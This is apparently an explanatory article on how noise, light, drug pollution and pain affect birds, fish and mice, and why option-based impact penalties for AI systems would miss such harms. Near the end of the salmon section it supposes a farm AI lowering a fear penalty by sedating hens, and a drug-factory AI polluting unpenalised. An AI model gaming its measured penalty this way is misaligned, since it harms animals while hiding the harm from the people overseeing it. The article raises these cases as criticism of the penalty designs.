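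In the laboratory part of the phantom road study, birds in noise fed less and scanned their surroundings more, as Intagliata reported for *Scientific American*. A bird that cannot hear a hawk coming has to look for it, and it can't eat while looking up. The food was still within reach, but feeding safely took longer, which may be why the migrating birds lost condition.

Schroeder, Nakagawa and colleagues (2012), in *Passerine Birds Breeding under Chronic Noise Experience Reduced Fitness*, studied house sparrows on Lundy, an island off the English coast. They compared nest boxes in a barn next to the island's generators with boxes in three quieter places. The generators ran from six in the morning until noon and produced an average of 68 dB(A) at the entrances of the 29 boxes in the barn. The team had routinely cross-fostered chicks for years, swapping them between nests at two days old. This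 let them separate the effect of where a chick grew up from the effect of its genetic parents' quality.

At 12 days old, chicks raised in the noisy barn weighed 0.74 grams (about 3%) less than chicks raised elsewhere. They were also less likely to leave the nest alive (fledge) and to join the breeding population. It is unclear how much lower their chance of fledging was, because the paper's text gives 21% in the noisy barn and 25% elsewhere, while the coefficients in its table imply about 62% and 73%. The sample was large, with 381 chicks in the noisy barn and 1,093 in the quieter places.

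The parents used the noisy boxes as often as the quiet ones, laid as many eggs and weighed about the same. But mothers in the noisy barn made about 2.3 fewer feeding visits per hour, and the same mothers fed their young more often when they bred somewhere quieter. Fathers showed no clear difference. Schroeder and her co-authors suspect that the generators drowned out communication between chicks and parents. A mother may not hear her chicks begging, or the chicks may not hear her arrive and so fail to beg.

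Only one barn was noisy, so something else about it could have harmed the chicks. To check, the team went back to 22 recordings of two other nests, where large cooling fans switched on and off, raising the noise to about 70 dB(A) when they ran. Mothers adjusted their feeding rate when the noise changed, which makes noise the more likely cause.

A nestling can't fetch food, so begging is one of its few ways to affect what happens to it. Begging achieves less when noise masks it, so the chick's empowerment falls somewhat, provided the engineer listed begging as an action. A measure that tracked only where the sparrows could go would show no difference between the two barns.

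Masking also affects animals that hunt or find mates by ear. In *Experimental Exposure to Noise Affects Hunting Behavior Already From a Young Age*, researchers played traffic noise to young owls while a hidden speaker imitated prey. The noise affected how the owls hunted, even though they had the same perches and space. In *Galápagos yellow warblers differ in behavioural plasticity in response to traffic noise*, warblers with roadside territories became more aggressive toward a simulated intruder when traffic noise was played, while those living more than 100 meters from the road became less aggressive. Each trial lasted four minutes, so the results can't show the effects of constant noise, but they suggest that birds used to traffic respond to it differently than other birds do.

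### Stress without an obvious loss

*Traffic noise causes physiological stress and impairs breeding migration behaviour in frogs* tested masking and stress separately in 66 female wood frogs caught on their way to breed. One playback experiment tested whether noise disrupted the females' travel toward a chorus of calling males, and another measured corticosterone in their blood. Noise had both effects, so it can reduce what an animal can do and stress it at the same time.

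Kleist and his co-authors studied wild birds around natural gas wells in New Mexico. They put up 240 nest boxes at 12 pairs of sites. The two sites in each pair had nearly identical equipment and similar human activity, but only one had large compressor engines running constantly. Noise at the boxes ranged from about 50 to 85 unweighted decibels, a scale that gives higher numbers than dB(A) for a low rumble. Western bluebirds, mountain bluebirds and ash-throated flycatchers used the boxes.

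The researchers expected noise to disrupt the birds' stress hormones, and it did, but in the opposite direction from the sage-grouse. Adult females and nestlings of all three species had less corticosterone in their blood at louder sites, based on samples from 65 females and 162 nestlings. When the researchers held nestlings in a cloth sack for ten minutes, however, those from louder boxes released more of the hormone. Laboratory animals under stress they cannot escape often show the same combination of a low resting level and a strong reaction to a new threat. Getting used to the noise would not easily explain the stronger reaction.

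Western bluebirds in noisier boxes also hatched fewer of their eggs. The effect was modest, as noise and tree cover together explained only about 4% of the variation across 133 nests. Kleist et al. also used 85% intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95%. The other two species, which tend to avoid noisy areas, showed no clear harm to hatching. The bluebirds nest as readily in loud places as in quiet ones, so a survey of occupied boxes would not have shown that fewer eggs were hatching.

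Selection is again a possible explanation. If weaker birds ended up in the loud boxes, they would have bred worse even without the noise. Kleist and colleagues found no sign that heavier females chose quieter boxes, but they did not check the males, and they acknowledge that weaker males may have settled in loud areas.

Noise may even have helped some of the young. Nestlings grew faster as noise rose to about 70 decibels and more slowly above that level. One possible reason is that jays and other nest predators avoid noisy areas, so moderate noise protects nests, while louder noise interferes with parental care.

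In the wild, a bird stressed by noise may also be missing alarm calls or finding less food. Zollinger, Dorado-Correa and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic noise exposure depresses plasma corticosterone and delays offspring growth*, removed most of these complications by studying captive zebra finches with unlimited food, plenty of nest boxes and no predators. The 88 adults bred twice in six indoor aviaries, once with recordings of Munich traffic and once without, and half of the aviaries had the noise first. The noise fluctuated between 65 and 85 dB(A) by day and was quieter at night. Without playback, the rooms were at 40 to 48 dB(A).

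Levels of the hormone corticosterone were about 15% lower under noise, and they didn't rise during courtship and nesting as they did in quiet conditions. Chicks in noise weighed nearly 4% less at ten days old (10.36 grams, compared with 10.75 in quiet), but the difference was no longer significant at 21 days. Noise had no significant effect on an immune measure or on how many young reached adulthood. In a related study with the same recordings, young finches exposed to the noise lost more of their telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes. Researchers link telomere shortening to a shorter life.

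Zollinger and her co-authors could not tell whether the birds had suppressed a stress response or had become used to the traffic. The effect of noise on the hormone was also small compared with the effect of taking the blood. Corticosterone more than doubled between samples taken within a minute of someone entering the room and those taken after three minutes. The analysis allowed for this delay, but a study with the typical number of birds would not have detected the effect of noise. Since hormone levels rose in the grouse and fell in the finches, a welfare penalty based on the assumption that low corticosterone is good could favor the wrong outcome.

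Zebra finch chicks depend on their parents for food, so masked begging could still explain their slower growth. Japanese quail chicks feed themselves, which removes that explanation. In *Effects of traffic noise exposure on corticosterone, glutathione and tonic immobility*, Flores, Penna and colleagues (2019) played city noise to 20 quail chicks for eight hours a day over eight days, while 20 others heard only rural background sounds. The two groups did not differ in weight, resting corticosterone, or how long they lay motionless after being turned on their backs, a standard test of fear. The noise group showed a slightly stronger hormone response to confinement, but this could have been chance (P = 0.08).

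The test was short. The noisy room averaged 70 decibels and the other 63, a much smaller difference than in the finch experiment. Flores and her co-authors cite an earlier playback experiment in which hens exposed to traffic noise did stay motionless for longer. They also list six field studies of young birds, in which noise variously raised, lowered or did not change stress hormones.

In a much harsher quail experiment, reported in *Exploring the effects of noise pollution on physiology and ptilochronology of birds*, Amjad, Ruby and colleagues (2024) kept 72 adult males in separate cages and exposed 54 of them to 90 decibels for five to six hours a day over 60 days. Corticosterone averaged 0.6 nanograms per milliliter in the quiet group, 0.7 with traffic noise and 0.9 with gunfire and aircraft. The paper contradicts itself on several other measurements, including whether reproductive hormones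 rose or fell, so it is weak evidence. Extreme noise in the wild doesn't reliably raise corticosterone. *Birds living near airports do not show consistently higher levels* reports this in its title for corticosterone in feathers.

### What the animals could still do

In each of these experiments, the animals exposed to noise largely kept their basic options. The table compares what they could do with what the quiet group could do.

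| Study | Reach food | Nest or display | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage-grouse, Blickley and colleagues | As before | As before | Yes |
| Migrating songbirds, Ware and colleagues | As before, but with more time spent on watch | Not applicable | Yes |
| Sparrow parents, Schroeder and colleagues | As before | As before | Yes |
| Sparrow chicks, Schroeder and colleagues | Only through parents, who came less often | Not applicable | No, in either group |
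| Bluebirds and flycatchers, Kleist and colleagues | Probably harder to find prey by ear | As before | Adults only |
| Zebra finches, Zollinger and colleagues | Unlimited | As before | No, in either group |
| Quail chicks, Flores and colleagues | Unlimited | Not applicable | No, in either group |

The noise did not take away any animal's ability to leave. The captive birds were equally confined in noisy and quiet conditions, so comparing the two would show no difference in where they could go. The clearest losses involve hearing, and they are greatest for the animals that depend on sound to get food. The captive finches' situation is the most like that of the hens with the compressor, but the measured harm to the finches was among the smallest.

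Food, shelter and safety may explain part of that, because a laboratory bird can make up for a difficulty that would cause a wild bird to lose its brood. If so, the finch results are a poor guide to how noise affects wild birds, although a hen house also provides food and shelter.

### Noise that birds had tried to avoid

Hormone levels and breeding success are indirect evidence of how an animal feels. Corticosterone also helps birds manage their energy and rises during normal courtship. A bird might raise a full brood while feeling miserable, or lose its eggs to something that never bothered it.

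*An experimental test of chronic traffic noise exposure on parental behaviour* (Liu, Gelok and colleagues, 2022) offers better evidence on this point because the team knew what their birds preferred. In an earlier test, zebra finches that could fly between two connected aviaries preferred a quiet one to one with loud noise recorded 15 meters from a highway, but did not avoid moderate noise recorded 300 meters away. The team then formed 30 breeding pairs from these birds and let each pair breed twice in the same cage, once with the loud recording at about 70 dB(A) and once with the moderate one at about 52 dB(A).

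The loud noise did not affect the number of eggs, the number of chicks that hatched or the weight of the young. But parents spent more time at the nest, and those with large broods fed their chicks more. Liu and her co-authors suggest that the extra care may have protected the chicks, while possibly harming the parents in ways that a single breeding season would not reveal. Only 13 pairs hatched chicks in both rounds, so the experiment could have missed small effects. Combining its results with those of the two earlier zebra finch studies, including the one by Zollinger and her co-authors, gave an effect on chick weight of −0.17 (95% interval −0.40 to 0.07), which is compatible with either no harm or a small one.

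The pairs had the same cage, food and nest box in both rounds, and could not leave in either. If an AI system had chosen the loud recording over the moderate one, a penalty based on where the birds could go would have been zero, and checking the number and weight of their chicks would also have revealed no harm. Yet in an earlier choice test, these birds had moved away from the loud noise. That test doesn't show whether the noise caused mild irritation, serious distress or something in between, and the birds' reaction may have changed in the 142 days or more before they bred.

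## What do lost sleep and low-level pollution do to animals that can still move and feed?

Noise and light can both keep birds awake. Suppose the farm system leaves a lamp on in the hen house all night. The hens can still walk to the feeder, the drinker, the perch and the nest box, and by some measures the lamp benefits them. If a hen can't find her way off the perch in the dark, she has one reachable place at midnight and 0 bits of empowerment. With the lamp on, she has four places and 2 bits. A decrease-only penalty based on the hens' empowerment would therefore be zero. An absolute penalty would apply, but only because the lamp gives the hens more options.

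The hens may lose sleep. A designer could add "rested" to the description of each state, so that lost sleep would count as a lost option if the lamp kept the hens from reaching the rested states. But the system would need a way to tell whether a hen was rested, and even telling whether a bird is asleep is hard.

### How researchers record sleep

Ostriches can sleep sitting upright with both eyes open, and great frigatebirds can sleep in flight, according to the review *Light, Sleep and Performance in Diurnal Birds* (Aulsebrook, Johnsson and Lesku, 2021). Watching a bird may therefore not show whether it is asleep, and the most informative method is to record its brain activity. Researchers implant electrodes over the surface of the brain and over a neck muscle, then connect them to a small logger on the bird's head that also senses movement.

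The recordings distinguish two kinds of sleep. In REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, brain activity resembles that of a waking bird. In non-REM sleep, the brain produces large, slow waves, and stronger waves indicate deeper sleep. Depth matters because an animal can make up for lost non-REM sleep by sleeping more deeply as well as by sleeping longer. The method also works on farm animals. *The Effects of Mild Disturbances on Sleep Behaviour in Laying Hens* used implanted electrodes and cameras together to record hens.

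Great tits are too small to carry the lightest loggers, so researchers film them in their nest boxes. They count a bird as asleep when its beak is tucked backwards under its shoulder feathers. A camera can show how long a bird sleeps this way, but not how deeply.

### Sleep lost under artificial light

Raap, Pinxten and Eens (2015), in *Light pollution disrupts sleep in free-living animals*, filmed wild great tits in a Belgian suburb in late winter. Eighteen birds spent one night in a dark nest box and the next in the same box with a small LED on, while nine others had two dark nights. The LED gave 1.6 lux at the floor of the box. Laboratories simulate a full moon with about 0.1 lux, and nearby street lamps lit the front of some boxes in this population with more than 8 lux.

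Under the LED, birds woke about 26 minutes earlier and slept 39 minutes less, a loss of just over 5%. They did not wake more often during the night. The analysis excludes nine of the 27 birds offered a lit box, because they never entered it once it was lit. All nine birds offered a second dark night came back. If the birds that stayed away were the most sensitive to light, 39 minutes understates the effect.

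Nesting birds lost much more sleep. Raap, Pinxten and Eens (2016), in *Artificial light at night disrupts sleep in female great tits (Parus major)*, repeated the test on mothers with ten-day-old chicks. In lit boxes, the mothers fell asleep 95 minutes later, woke 74 minutes earlier and slept 56% less. On the following dark night, they slept 25% more than on the first night, recovering less than half of the sleep they had lost. The light also made the chicks beg at night, which may have kept the mothers awake. According to *Artificial light at night causes an unexpected increase in oxalate*, nestlings in natural darkness never begged, and some mothers in lit boxes did not sleep at all.

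*White and Amber Light at Night Disrupt Sleep Physiology in Birds* (Aulsebrook, Connelly and colleagues, 2020) reports brain recordings from nine pigeons kept under white light of about 18 lux, similar to street lighting, for a whole 12-hour night. The pigeons lost 3.3 hours of non-REM sleep. They regained 1.4 hours by napping the next day but none the following night, when their sleep was also shallower than normal. By the second day their sleep looked normal again, although they had not made up the remaining 1.9 hours.

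The team also exposed eight Australian magpies to about 10 lux for the first four hours of the night. The magpies lost 76% of their usual non-REM sleep in those hours under white light and 48% under amber light. Pigeons lost 44% under white light and 37% under amber over the same hours, and the team found no sign that color affected how much they lost. Once the lights went off, the magpies quickly caught up on non-REM sleep, but they did not recover the REM sleep they had lost, which was 36 minutes under white light and 19 under amber.

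These figures probably exaggerate what most wild birds lose. The captive birds couldn't move away from the light, and the experiments were too short to show whether they would get used to it. *Cavities shield birds from effects of artificial light at night on sleep* reports that nest boxes protected great tits' sleep when a 1.6-lux LED was mounted at the entrance rather than inside. *Endocrine–circadian interactions in birds*, a review of light pollution and bird hormones, likewise reports that effects are typically much stronger in the laboratory than in the field.

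Brent Pease and Neil Gilbert combined satellite images of light pollution with more than 60 million recordings of bird sounds for *Light pollution prolongs avian activity* (2025). Averaged over 583 species that are active by day, light pollution added 50 minutes to the period in which birds sang and called. Most of the recordings came from devices that birdwatchers had installed in places such as backyards. The birds didn't necessarily sleep 50 minutes less, because birds also nap. According to Connecticut Public's *Artificial light has essentially lengthened birds' day* (2025), nobody knows exactly how the change affects the birds.

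### Effects on the following day

A tired bird can still walk, fly and eat, but it may do other things less well. Johnsson, Connelly and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss impairs cognitive performance and alters song output in Australian magpies*, tested this using two food wells, one with a black lid and one with a white lid. Each magpie first learned which color hid the mealworms. After the birds had a night of normal, half or no sleep, the researchers put the food under the other color. Sleep-deprived magpies took longer to make a first attempt and were less likely to take part or finish. Those that did the test also performed worse than rested birds.

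Most option-based measures would not detect this decline. The magpie could still open the lid over the food, so an engineer who listed its actions and the places it could reach would find no difference. Attainable utility would not fall either, because a perfect learner would still have found the mealworms. The engineer would detect the loss only by also modeling how well the magpie learns.

The size of the effect is uncertain. At most nine magpies took part in each condition, and the researchers kept them awake by approaching, tapping the aviary or gently touching them, which may have frightened them as well as tired them. *The effects of sleep disturbance on a songbird's vocal performance* (Gaviraghi Mussoi, MacQueen and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, because two people stayed in a room with 13 caged common mynahs to disturb their sleep. The mynahs sang less the next day, even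 when the disturbance lasted only half the night, but their simple contact calling did not change significantly. Birds sing to attract mates and defend territories, so a wild mynah that sang less after a bad night could have more trouble doing either, even though it was still physically able to sing.

Light at realistic levels has affected daytime performance less than a night with people in the room. Peafowl solved a simple feeding problem as well after a lit night as after a dark one, according to the review by Aulsebrook and colleagues, although the experimenters did not confirm that the birds had slept badly. Indian house crows did worse on spatial and pattern-learning tasks, but under constant light. City noise disrupts magpies' sleep, but it did not change their scores on four tasks in *Experimental playback of urban noise does not affect cognitive performance*, which tested seven to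 nine birds per task. Anyone who judged birds by their performance the next morning could therefore overlook a considerable loss of sleep.

Some of the harm may appear only when birds breed. blue News (2025) reported on a comparison of great tits in cities and forests. City birds were more restless at night the more brightly lit their nest sites were, and they warmed their eggs less and raised fewer young. Cities differ from forests in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that light was the cause. McGlade, Capilla-Lasheras and colleagues (2023) supported one part of the explanation with an experiment, in *Experimental light at night explains differences in activity onset*. They put 1.8-lux LEDs in forest nest boxes, and the females there began their day earlier, as city females do. In *Exposure to artificial light at night accelerates seasonal reproductive development*, Wanamaker,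 Diedrich and colleagues (2026) found that light also sped up a North American songbird's preparation for breeding and made the bird more active at night, but did not make it leave on migration earlier.

Some birds perform or breed well on little sleep, however. White-crowned sparrows sleep 63% less at night in the migration season and still do well at pecking keys in sequence for food, but their performance fell when researchers deprived them of a similar amount of sleep outside that season. Male pectoral sandpipers, which breed under the midnight sun, compete for females around the clock. One was active more than 95% of the time for 19 days, and the males that slept least fathered the most young. A welfare penalty based only on hours of sleep would treat these males as the worst off. They may well have been exhausted, since their brief naps were unusually deep, and we can't infer how they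 felt from their breeding success.

### Whether birds mind the light

The zebra finches in the previous section moved away from loud traffic noise when they had the choice, but the evidence on which light conditions birds prefer is contradictory. Ulgezen, Käpylä and colleagues (2019), in *The preference and costs of sleeping under light at night*, let great tits from a city and a forest choose where to roost. The birds preferred dim light of 1.5 lux to darkness, and green light to white. Yet a third of the Belgian great tits had refused to enter nest boxes lit at almost exactly 1.5 lux.

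The preferred light had drawbacks. Birds under white light became active almost three hours earlier than birds in darkness, according to *Birds don't mind the light if it's dim enough*, a summary of the experiment, and birds under either color used more energy. Their memory and learning did not suffer. The level of oxalic acid in their blood, a marker of sleep debt in rats and humans, did not change either. This is weak evidence against sleep debt, because studies of birds under artificial light have found the level going up, going down or staying the same.

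Ulgezen and her co-authors suggest that birds choose light because it gives them more time to find food and mates. Wild birds may have better alternatives. In *Do Wild Great Tits Avoid Exposure to Light at Night?*, three males that nested beside lamp posts were exposed to much less light than their nest boxes were, so they had probably found darker places to roost. Three birds are too few to show whether wild great tits avoid light, and a bird that avoids a lit box may be afraid of predators or wary of something new.

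The evidence that artificial light changes birds' bodies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them feel bad. The best hint of an unpleasant experience is rebound sleep. A great tit that sleeps 25% more after a lit night evidently needed sleep it did not get, and people find that kind of need unpleasant. The magpies' reluctance to try for mealworms also resembles fatigue in people. It's reasonable to suspect the birds felt tired, but none of these experiments tested whether a bird would give something up to make up lost sleep.

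### Drugs that make young salmon bolder

Pollution can act on an animal's brain without disabling its body. Many human medicines pass through wastewater treatment into rivers, and some affect brain chemistry that fish share with people. *How Human Medicines Are Disrupting Aquatic Ecosystems* describes a survey of 258 rivers in 104 countries, in which 53 of the 61 drugs assessed were widespread. Laboratory studies have linked such drugs to death and deformity in fish, but generally only at high doses. Low doses more commonly affect behavior.

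The largest field experiment on this question found that a drug improved the animals' measured performance. Jack Brand and colleagues at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU) put slow-release implants in 279 young Atlantic salmon from a hatchery, as described in SLU's *Pharmaceutical pollution affects migration in Atlantic salmon* (2025). Some fish got clobazam, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and epilepsy, some got the opioid painkiller tramadol, some got both, and a control group got implants without any drug. The doses matched levels that researchers often find in the environment. The team then used transmitters to track the fish for 28 kilometers down the River Dal to the Baltic Sea, past two hydropower dams.

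More than twice as many salmon reached the sea with clobazam as without any drug, according to Weisberger in *Salmon migration affected by drug pollution in water from antianxiety medication*. They also passed the dams two to eight times faster, according to Weisberger. Michigan Public's *Anxiety drugs found in rivers make salmon take more risks* (2025) reports that they passed two to three times faster, which shortened the trip by about five hours on average. Five hours is about 2% of a 10-to-13-day journey, so arriving earlier can hardly explain the higher success rate. Salmon usually hesitate at the dams, where turbine blades can kill them, so spending less time there may itself have been safer.

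Brand suspects that the medicated fish swam straight through because they were less cautious and didn't wait for others. Laboratory tests support this. Young salmon normally stay close together for protection, but those given clobazam swam farther apart, even with a predator nearby. They could presumably still form a tight shoal, but did so less.

An option-based penalty would therefore be small. Unmedicated salmon could also have swum straight past the dam, so if clobazam changed only their willingness to do so, their attainable utility for reaching the sea stayed the same. An engineer who instead estimated the salmon's abilities from how many arrived would conclude that the drug had more than doubled their chances of reaching the sea. Under a decrease-only penalty, an AI system running a drug factory could then discharge clobazam without being penalized.

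### Why better performance need not mean better welfare

Nobody knows what happened to the salmon after they reached the Baltic, where they would have met many new predators. If looser shoals make them easier to catch, the drug could improve their chances of survival in the river but reduce them at sea. An AI system that assessed the drug's effects only up to the river mouth would count the improvement but not any additional deaths at sea.

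A related drug had the opposite effect. In *Psychoactive pollutant alters movement dynamics of fish in a natural lake system*, researchers gave young brown trout temazepam, a benzodiazepine like clobazam. Fewer of the exposed trout completed their migration, possibly because predators ate more of them, particularly where the river met the lake. *GABAergic anxiolytic drug in water increases migration behaviour in salmon* found that a third benzodiazepine, oxazepam, made young salmon migrate more intensively, as measured by laps of a large pool over 70 hours. These drugs may make fish bolder, which could explain all three results, since boldness could help fish at turbines but make pike more likely to eat them. But the experiments also differed in species and place, so this is only one possible explanation.

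Even a salmon that migrated successfully and survived to old age might not have felt better for it. Animals often perform well because something is wrong. The zebra finches in loud noise fed their large broods more, and a bird fleeing a hawk may fly faster than at any other time. Performance can also stay the same while feelings change. Tramadol, a painkiller, had no apparent effect on the salmon's migration, but that doesn't show whether it changed what they felt.

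Clobazam may have made the medicated salmon feel better than the others. The drug relieves anxiety in people, and fish have similar brain chemistry. If salmon feel fear at the sound of a turbine, clobazam may have spared them some of it. It may equally have slowed their reactions without changing how they felt. The team measured the salmon's movement and spacing, and in *Slow-Release Pharmaceutical Implants in Ecotoxicology* it measured how the drugs built up in the tissues of 256 other young salmon. None of these measurements can distinguish a calm fish from one that only acts calm. Brand told Cosmos, in *Salmon on benzos warn of pharmaceutical pollution's untold impacts*, that the team next wants to use tags that can record stress levels and attacks by predators.

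Those tags would provide evidence about the salmon's bodies, but a drug that suppresses fear may also suppress the usual signs of stress, whether or not the animal is safe. Any penalty that relies on those signs has the same problem. For example, a farm system penalized for frightened hens could reduce the penalty by removing whatever frightens them or by putting a sedative in their water.

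## How much does pain reduce what an animal can do?

Pain is the harm most likely to reduce an animal's options, because painful injuries are often disabling too. But some injuries may hurt for weeks without limiting where the animal can go. To find out whether they do, researchers need a way to measure pain that does not depend on how well the animal moves, and they can use painkillers for this.

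### Detecting injury and feeling pain

Nociception is the detection of damaging heat, pressure or chemicals by nerve endings called nociceptors. The body can react to their signals without any feeling. *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents* cites the standard human definition of pain, which is an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience linked to actual or possible tissue damage.

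A limp may reflect only nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, without felt pain. *Do Laying Hens with Keel Bone Fractures Experience Pain?* (Nasr, Nicol and Murrell, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which birds without a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, showed the same supposed signs of pain as intact birds.

It also seems possible to remove the unpleasantness and leave the detection. Mice learn to avoid a place where they have had an inflamed paw. *In vivo and in vitro Characterization of a Partial Mu Opioid Receptor Agonist* reports that low doses of two opioids prevented this avoidance without affecting the mice's sensory thresholds. The same doses did not make uninjured mice prefer the place where they got the drug, so the opioids probably did not prevent the avoidance just by being pleasant.

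An animal in pain may show little sign of it. Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*, note that prey species are less likely to show pain, since doing so could attract predators. Extra resting is also hard to notice in chickens bred for meat (broilers), because healthy ones sit about 80% of the time.

Researchers look for behavior that a reflex could not easily produce. They can give an injured animal a painkiller and see whether it gets better at a complex task, or let it choose between food with and without the drug. In a conditioned place preference test, the animal gets the painkiller in one distinctive place and a salt-water injection in another. Later, with no drug in its body, it chooses between the two places. If only injured animals prefer the place where they had the drug, the drug probably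 relieved their pain.

### Lame broilers

Lameness affects almost 30% of intensively reared broilers in the UK, according to Caplen and colleagues. Researchers score a bird's gait from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to walk). A bird that scores 3 has trouble maneuvering and accelerating but can still cross a pen.

*Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (McGeown, Danbury and colleagues, 1999) timed broilers on an obstacle course. Sound birds took about 11 seconds, lame birds about 34, and lame birds given carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, 18. With one step per second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reachability of the far end would be 0.90 for a sound bird, 0.71 for a lame one and 0.83 for a lame one on carprofen. Lameness would therefore lower a discounted measure, but only because of the delay, and it would not change an undiscounted measure if the bird was certain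 to finish.

Lame birds also find other ways to get what they need. Weeks and colleagues (2000), in *The behaviour of broiler chickens and its modification by lameness*, watched broilers between 39 and 49 days old. Sound birds ate more than 50 times in 24 hours and the lamest only about 30 times, but the lame birds ate for longer at each visit, so total feeding time was the same. Lame birds lay down for almost half of their feeding time, whereas sound birds usually stood to eat. Checking only whether the birds could reach the feeder, or how long they spent at it, would not reveal a problem.

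Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, tested whether lame birds seek pain relief. They trained lame and sound broilers from commercial flocks to distinguish two feeds by color, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, and then offered both at once. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer the bird, the larger the share of its diet that came from the drugged feed. In older experiments summarized in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, rats with arthritis likewise chose to take painkillers, while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

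The evidence that lame broilers dose themselves with carprofen may not be reliable. Caplen and colleagues point out that birds differed in how much they ate and that their lameness changed during the experiment. At the end, lame birds had no more carprofen in their blood than sound ones, which is hard to reconcile with self-dosing. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2011 study by Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate the finding.

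*Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens* (2008) also reports a negative result from a self-medication test. Young hens with trimmed beaks ate no more feed containing the painkiller carprofen than hens with intact beaks. This doesn't rule out pain from trimming, since the trim was light, removing about a third of the beak. Carprofen also may not relieve pain from cut nerves, in which case the hens could not have learned to choose it for pain relief.

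Hothersall and colleagues injected the drugs instead, and used two tests that motivated the birds to different degrees. In one, they stood each broiler in 4 centimeters of tepid water, which broilers mildly dislike sitting in, and timed how long it took to sit down, up to 15 minutes. Lame birds sat down after an average of 141 seconds, but those given meloxicam, another anti-inflammatory painkiller, lasted 327 seconds. Birds that weren't lame stood for about 14 minutes with or without the drug. Each group had 16 to 22 birds.

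The other test put a low barrier between the feeder and the drinker in the birds' own pen for five hours. Sound birds stepped onto it about 14 times on average, and lame birds 3.4 times. Meloxicam raised the lame birds' average only to 4.2, which was not a significant change. The drug seems to have helped lame birds stand when sitting meant getting wet, but it did not lead them to walk around more. Hothersall and colleagues suggest that the birds may have been used to sitting still, and that a single session was too short to break the habit.

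Anti-inflammatory drugs can improve the joint itself, so pain relief is not the only possible explanation for the longer standing times. The team therefore also tried butorphanol, an opioid that does not act on inflammation, and it had no effect on standing time. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* also reports that meloxicam did not change the gait or behavior of moderately lame birds.

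Pain may affect even broilers that walk normally. Riber, Herskin and colleagues (2020), in *Are changes in behavior of fast-growing broilers with slight gait impairment*, selected 192 birds with gaits from normal to slightly impaired, none of which had visible trouble getting around. They gave each bird carprofen on one day and salt water on another. On carprofen, the birds spent less time inactive and more time moving about, and the effect did not depend on their gait score. Three quarters of the birds had at least one leg or foot disorder. The researchers could not tell whether carprofen had relieved pain, inflammation or both. If it relieved pain, a penalty based on how well the birds could walk would have missed that pain.

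### Hens with broken keels

The keel is the ridge of the breastbone that anchors a hen's flight muscles. Keel fractures are very common in laying hens, though the rate depends on their housing, and farmers can't easily tell which hens have them.

Nasr, Nicol and Murrell trained 58 hens to fly down from a perch for a mealworm. Dissection later confirmed that 35 had a fractured keel and 23 did not. After an injection of salt water, hens with fractures took an average of 26.3 seconds to come down from a perch 150 centimeters high, compared with 20.6 seconds after the painkiller butorphanol. From 100 centimeters, the drug cut their time from 16.9 to 12.5 seconds. It made almost no difference to hens without fractures.

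Even with butorphanol, hens with fractures were slower than hens without them. The dose may have been too low to relieve all their pain, or the deformed bone and weakened muscles may have made flying harder. The drug could also have affected the hens' mood or behavior in ways unrelated to pain. The experimenter knew which injection each hen had received, and all the hens had been through an earlier round of tests with morphine. According to Hothersall and colleagues, anti-inflammatory painkillers did not speed up hens with fractures in a later study, which is the reverse of the pattern in broilers.

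A place preference test gives some evidence about mood. In *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013) tested 35 hens with healed keel fractures and 12 without. Over three days, each hen spent 12 half-hour sessions in a colored enclosure after injections of either butorphanol or salt water. The team then repeated the procedure with the other injection and a different color. Finally, each hen chose seven times between the two colors in a T-shaped maze, with no drug in her body.

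Hens with healed fractures preferred the color they associated with the painkiller butorphanol, while hens without fractures had no preference. If butorphanol were simply enjoyable, the hens without fractures should have preferred its color too. According to *Fear, anxiety, and production in laying hens with healed keel bone fractures*, the bone usually heals within four to six weeks, so the hens with healed fractures may have been in pain long after the break.

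The test shows that the hens valued relief, but not how much. They could enter either arm of the maze without extra effort or sacrifice. If they had had to push through a heavy door or skip a meal to reach the butorphanol color, their choices would have been better evidence of how bad the pain was.

A lack of preference is weak evidence that an animal feels fine. In *Examining affective structure in chickens*, Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018) found that hens avoided places where they had experienced puffs of air or sprays of water. They did not avoid places where they had met a robotic snake or heard other hens' alarm calls, though one would expect those experiences to be at least as unpleasant.

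### Mice that move normally

In broilers and hens, the injury affects a body part the animal needs for walking or flying. Pain researchers often give mice an injury that makes one hind paw very sensitive but leaves the mouse able to run. They measure the sensitivity by pressing a thin filament against the paw and recording the force at which the mouse pulls away. This tests nociception, so it can't show whether the mouse is in pain when nobody is touching its paw.

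Mogil, Graham and colleagues (2010), in *Hypolocomotion, asymmetrically directed behaviors (licking, lifting, flinching, and shaking)*, constricted a nerve in one hind leg of mice. The paw became much more sensitive, especially in the first two weeks. But in one-hour sessions between 1 and 28 days after surgery, the injured mice walked and reared up as much as mice that had not had surgery, and they licked, lifted and shook the injured paw no more often.

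Urban, Scherrer and colleagues likewise found few changes in the daily behavior of mice with nerve injuries or inflammation (*Behavioral indices of ongoing pain are largely unchanged in male mice*, 2011). The mice may not have been in lasting pain at all. In a commentary, Flecknell (2011) wrote that the results raise major concerns about whether such mice are a valid model of chronic pain in people.

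Place preference tests suggest that at least some injured mice have lasting pain. He, Tian and colleagues used these tests to detect ongoing pain in mice with injured tissue or nerves (*Negative reinforcement reveals non-evoked ongoing pain in mice*, 2012). However, these were not the same mice that had moved normally in the earlier experiments. To find out whether mice can move normally while in lasting pain, researchers would have to record daily activity and relief-seeking in the same animals.

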